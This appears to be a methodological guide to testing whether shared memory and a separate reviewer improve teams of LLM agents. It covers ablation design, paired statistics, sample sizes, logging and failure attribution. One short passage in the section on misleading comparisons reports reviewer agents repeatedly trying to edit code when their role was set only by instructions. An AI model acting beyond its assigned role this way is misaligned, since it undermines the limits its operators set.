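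| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | The starting point |
| One agent with retries, at the full team's budget | What the extra computation buys without a team |
| Team with neither shared memory nor a reviewer | The effect of splitting the work |
| Team with shared memory only | Memory without review |
| Team with a reviewer only | Review without memory |
| Team with both | The complete system |

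The four team versions form a factorial test, covering every combination of with and without shared memory and with and without review. The harness can remove only the sharing by giving each agent a private store that it uses through the same commands. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, agents running on GPT-6 Astra still wrote to their stores in all 50 runs after this change, so only the sharing had been removed. The harness removes review by accepting each specialist's first candidate.

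The retry version needs a rule for when to try again, based only on information the system would have in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists failed unit tests, compiler errors and format checks as suitable signals. If no such signal is available, the agent can attempt the task several times and submit its most common answer. The hidden grader must not trigger retries. In the olympiad experiment by Yang and colleagues, the evaluator that triggered them knew the answers.

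According to Jarmak, testing whether lessons from earlier tasks help requires three versions of the system: one with the written lessons, one with no memory, and one that gives the agent the raw record of its earlier work. If the raw record helps as much as the lessons, past experience is useful but writing lessons from it adds nothing. The main comparison should cover only tasks for which the memory had something relevant to return, and the result for all tasks should be reported separately. Whatever writes the memory must never see the grader's answers, because it could store them.

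Lessons also make tasks depend on one another, since an error stored after the tenth task can affect the next ninety. The builder should therefore repeat the whole series several times, each time starting with an empty memory and changing the order of the tasks.

### An invented result

Suppose the six versions produce these results. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
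|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 55% | 10,000 |
| One agent with retries | 65% | 60,000 |
| Team with neither | 60% | 30,000 |
| Team with memory | 63% | 36,000 |
| Team with review | 66% | 50,000 |
| Team with both | 67% | 60,000 |

Memory alone adds 3 points and review alone adds 6. If the gains simply added up, the team with both would reach 69%. It reaches 67%, so the gains overlap by 2 points:

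67 − 66 − 63 + 60 = −2

A small overlap is normal even when memory and review fix unrelated errors. Memory reduces the failure rate from 40% to 37%, a relative cut of 7.5%, and review reduces it to 34%, a relative cut of 15%. Applying both cuts in turn would leave a failure rate of 31.5%, or 68.5% accuracy. The remaining 1.5 points of overlap suggest that memory and review fix some of the same errors. In the debt example, either a shared definition of borrowings or a reviewer that knows the definition would prevent the mistake.

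Because of the overlap, the credit that memory and review each get also depends on which is added first. Memory adds 3 points for a team without a reviewer but only 1 point for a team that has one. A builder might therefore keep memory if they add it before the reviewer but drop it if they add it after.

Adding review to the basic team uses 20,000 more tokens per task and raises accuracy by 6 points, which works out to 20,000 / 0.06, or about 333,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. By the same calculation, adding memory takes 200,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer in the basic team and a million in the reviewed team. The complete team beats one agent with retries by only 2 points at the same budget, so most of its 12-point lead over a single attempt may come from the extra computation.

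### The closest published experiments

No published experiment appears to have independently varied shared memory and the use of a separate reviewer in a team of agents, so their joint effect has to be inferred from experiments that vary one of them or that study a single agent.

Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) come closest to measuring whether memory and review raised correctness in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*. They tested one agent on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. A small model proposes actions, and a slower planner running on Qwen2.5-7B takes over when the agent gets stuck. The agent's memory holds records of earlier attempts, and its review module blocks invalid actions and sometimes calls a critic.

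| Version | Tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.0% | 51.7 |
| Memory | 26.9% | 53.8 |
| Review | 41.3% | 64.3 |
| Both | 43.2% | 64.6 |

The completion gains overlap by about 1 point. But a fixed program did most of the reviewing. It blocked about 20 actions per episode in the version without memory, while the critic stepped in only once or twice. The result is closer to a test of an external checker than of a reviewer.

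The effect of memory is also uncertain. The paper's scores for its 30 individual tasks average 64.7 with review alone, not 64.3, which would put review alone slightly ahead of review and memory combined. Adding memory to review changed individual task scores by −23 to +18 points. Memory alone raised the average by 2.2 points, but the variation between tasks implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the gain may be chance.

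In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five additions to a single agent, including a working memory and a prompt for the agent to evaluate its progress after each step. The table shows four of the combinations, all of which include tools, on questions that require several facts. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Neither | Memory | Self-review | Both |
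|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 10 runs | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one run | 0.369 | 0.412 | 0.441 | 0.431 |

Self-review hurt the small model and seemed to help the large one. With the large model, memory and self-review each raised the score when used alone, but adding memory to self-review brought no further gain. This resembles the invented example, though it comes from one run of 100 questions with an old model.

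Two additions can also raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two ways of improving a team's memory on planning problems. Matching stored lessons to the agent's role and situation raised the score from 25.4 to 26.3. Testing repaired lessons before saving them raised it from 25.4 to 27.4, and doing both raised it to 29.2. Memory stayed on throughout, and the tests checked lessons instead of the team's work, so this isn't the missing experiment either.

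The value of a memory also depends on how the agent reasons. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a simulated delivery job, scored by hourly profit. Replacing a basic memory with a more structured one raised profit from 8.5 to 30.7 when the agent alternated between reasoning and acting. The gain was smaller and less consistent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Adding up gains from different papers is therefore unreliable.

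### Comparing the versions task by task

Because every version attempts the same tasks, the builder can make a paired comparison, looking at two versions' results task by task. Most tasks are easy enough for both versions to solve or too hard for either, so only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose correctness changed when the reviewer was added. If the reviewer made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With six gains and no losses, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

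Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, applied the test to a memory of lessons from an agent's earlier attempts at the same task. On 69 questions about a knowledge graph, an agent that explored a tree of possible actions answered ten questions correctly only with the memory and two only without it (p = 0.039). When the agent made five separate attempts instead, the counts were five and four (p = 1.0). On 89 command-line tasks, again with separate attempts, they were eight and six (p = 0.79).

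Li and Tao conclude that the effect of memory depends on the search method. They may be right, but a significant gain with one method and an insignificant gain with another don't establish this. Establishing it requires a direct test of the difference between the two gains. A builder who finds a significant gain from review and an insignificant one from memory needs the same test before concluding that review helps more.

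Suppose the test has 400 tasks and each change to the system alters the outcome of 60 of them, or 15%.

| Comparison | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review against neither | 42 | 18 | 6 points | 0.003 |
| Memory against neither | 36 | 24 | 3 points | 0.16 |
| Both against review alone | 32 | 28 | 1 point | 0.70 |

Only the gain from review is clear. Even that gain would have had a p-value of about 0.08 if the builder had kept only the two accuracy figures, 60% and 66%, and treated them as results from separate sets of tasks. The harness therefore needs to save the result of every task.

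The comparison is valid only if both versions received the same task. In one of Jarmak's designs, the tasks had the same name but were different, because one version worked on an altered copy of the code repository and the other on the original.

### How many tasks the test needs

The required number of tasks depends on the gain that the builder wants to detect and on how many tasks change outcome. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for small gains, comes to roughly

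number of tasks = 7.85 × c / g²

where c is the share of tasks that change outcome and g is the gain. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real gain of that size four times in five. For a 5-point gain when 15% of tasks change outcome:

7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 tasks

If the same share of tasks changes outcome, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 120 tasks and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,300. The gain is harder to detect when more tasks change outcome in both directions. In Kotawala's example, accuracy rises from 60% to 65% and about a third of tasks change outcome, so the test needs 1,028 tasks. Kotawala also warns that applying a simple correction for pairing to the output of three common calculators and formulas gives about half the number of tasks needed.

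The overlap between memory and review is much harder to measure, because it is a difference between two differences. If 15% of tasks change in each comparison and the two sets of changes are unrelated, detecting a 2-point overlap takes about 5,900 tasks. Most builders can't run that many. They can still choose between the four versions, but they should describe the overlap as an estimate.

A study with 100 tasks, 15 of which change outcome, can reliably detect a gain of about 11 points. It would detect a real 5-point gain only about one time in six. A typical result would be ten tasks gained and five lost (p = 0.30), which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 12, so it wouldn't show that the reviewer is useless.

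Small studies also exaggerate the gains they detect. If adding memory or review changes the result on 15 of 100 tasks, at least 12 of those 15 must improve for the gain to be significant, which is a net gain of 9 points. If the real gain is 5 points, every significant gain in such a study will overstate it.

The same system can get different results on the same task from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited by Jarmak, studied 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs. In Jarmak's own smaller test, one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another on five tasks. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, and the task responsible for most of the original lead showed no difference.

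Liu's results contain a similar reversal. An agent with tools, planning, structured reasoning and self-review scored 0.254 in one run, the third-best of 32 combinations. Over ten runs it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the 11 combinations for which Liu lists repeated results.

Three runs of each version are a workable minimum, according to Jarmak. The builder should average the results into one score per task for each version, because running 100 tasks three times does not produce 300 separate tasks. These averages are not simple passes and failures, so a paired t-test or a similar method replaces McNemar's test.

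### What to log

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every candidate, graded after the run ends | Counting repairs and damage |
| Every verdict, with missing verdicts marked as such | Calculating recall and the false-rejection rate |
| Every critique, and whether the disputed part changed | Counting ignored critiques |
| Every memory entry that an agent read or wrote | Checking whether stored information reached the agents |
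| Tokens, cost and time for every call, including failed ones | Calculating tokens per additional correct answer |
| The versions of the models, instructions, tools, harness and grader | Checking that two runs are comparable |

The harness has to save rejected candidates as well as final answers. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the reviewer rejected a correct answer.

A memory that no agent reads can't have improved the answer. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent worked on a task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The builder can leave tasks like this out of the estimate of the tool's effect, but only under a rule set before seeing the scores. They still belong in the overall result, since users will bring such tasks too.

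The logs can also show a change in behaviour that has no clear effect on accuracy. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of which peers had been worth consulting. Agents running on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B more often consulted peers who had relevant evidence, but the effect on their final answers was uncertain. From accuracy alone, the researchers couldn't have told whether the agents used the memory or ignored it.

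### Comparisons that mislead

If the reviewer is also the grader, every wrong answer it accepts counts as a success. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measured this error in teams with a planner, an executor that does the work and a reviewer, using a separate program to grade the results. In runs that mixed models from three companies, reviewers approved 49.4% of the submissions that the program marked as failing. Counting missing verdicts as rejections lowers the figure to 22.3%.

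Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 49% of the wrong ones. It then approves 74% of all answers, so using its verdicts as grades would overstate accuracy by 14 points.

TeamBench also ran 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, with and without the reviewer. Removing the reviewer raised the average partial score by 5.5 points, which the reviewer's approvals alone would not have shown.

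Even with a separate grader, a builder who reads the failures, rewrites the reviewer's instructions and tests again on the same tasks is fitting the system to those tasks. Jarmak recommends setting aside some tasks before development starts and using them only for the final comparison.

Counting retries as review is a different mistake. A rejection gives the specialist another attempt, which might have succeeded without any critique. In the coding experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a gate that rejected everything without checking raised accuracy by about 6 points. Two extra versions can separate the effects:

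- The harness returns the candidates that the reviewer rejected, but replaces each critique with "try again". The difference from full review is the value of the critique.
- The harness returns the same number of candidates, chosen at random, with the same message. The difference from the first version is the value of choosing the right candidates.

A reviewer may also do the work itself. Kim and colleagues compared TeamBench roles set only by instructions with roles enforced by the operating system. Reviewers tried to edit the code 256 times when roles were set only by instructions and 72 times when they were enforced, but the success rates did not differ reliably. If a reviewer can edit the output, part of the apparent benefit of review may come from having a second specialist.

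When an experiment removes several parts at once, it is impossible to tell which one mattered. The Station experiment, for example, removed the Supervisor and the reflection step together. The problem can be hard to spot when one part has several effects. Removing a reviewer may also remove a different model, a fresh context window and a quarter of the token budget. To measure the effect of the review itself, a builder can keep that model and its budget but use them for another attempt at the task.

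### Tracing a wrong output to its cause

The factorial test shows how often the system fails, but not why a particular run failed. Failure attribution traces a wrong output to the agent and step that caused it. The cause often comes well before the visible error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the final failure symptom.

Researchers define the cause of a failure differently, and the choice of definition matters in a system with a reviewer. Suppose a specialist wrongly includes leases in Northfield's debt, the reviewer accepts the figure, and the supervisor uses it in the comparison. *DCFA* (2026) defines the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which is the specialist's. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the first step after which failure was inevitable. If no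 later agent would check the figure, that step is the reviewer's acceptance, because until then the reviewer could have caught the error. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents and steps, so it could name both the specialist and the reviewer.

Recording both the specialist's mistake and the reviewer's is more useful for improving the system, because the specialist may need a clearer assignment and the reviewer may need better evidence.

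Automatic methods are still poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. Jarmak reports a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best result for the exact step was 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, and picking any of its steps counts as correct. In a team of three, guessing the agent at random would be right about a third of the time.

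A later method by Ma and colleagues, which analyses cause and effect between steps, found the right step in 36.2% of cases, according to Jarmak. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step-level results than methods that prompt a language model, with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. Its method scores the steps without generating any text. Nearly two thirds of the steps named by Ma's method are still wrong, so a builder can use these methods to decide where to look first but shouldn't rewrite an agent's instructions based on their output alone.

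A person should also rule out faults outside the agents, such as a broken tool, an outdated document or a grader that rejects correct answers. The builder can then test a suspected cause by replaying the run. The harness restores the state just before the suspected step, replaces that step's output with a correct one, and lets the agents continue. It should do this several times, and do the same number of replays with the original output, because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt by luck. If the corrected runs succeed no more often than the uncorrected ones, the builder should look for another cause.
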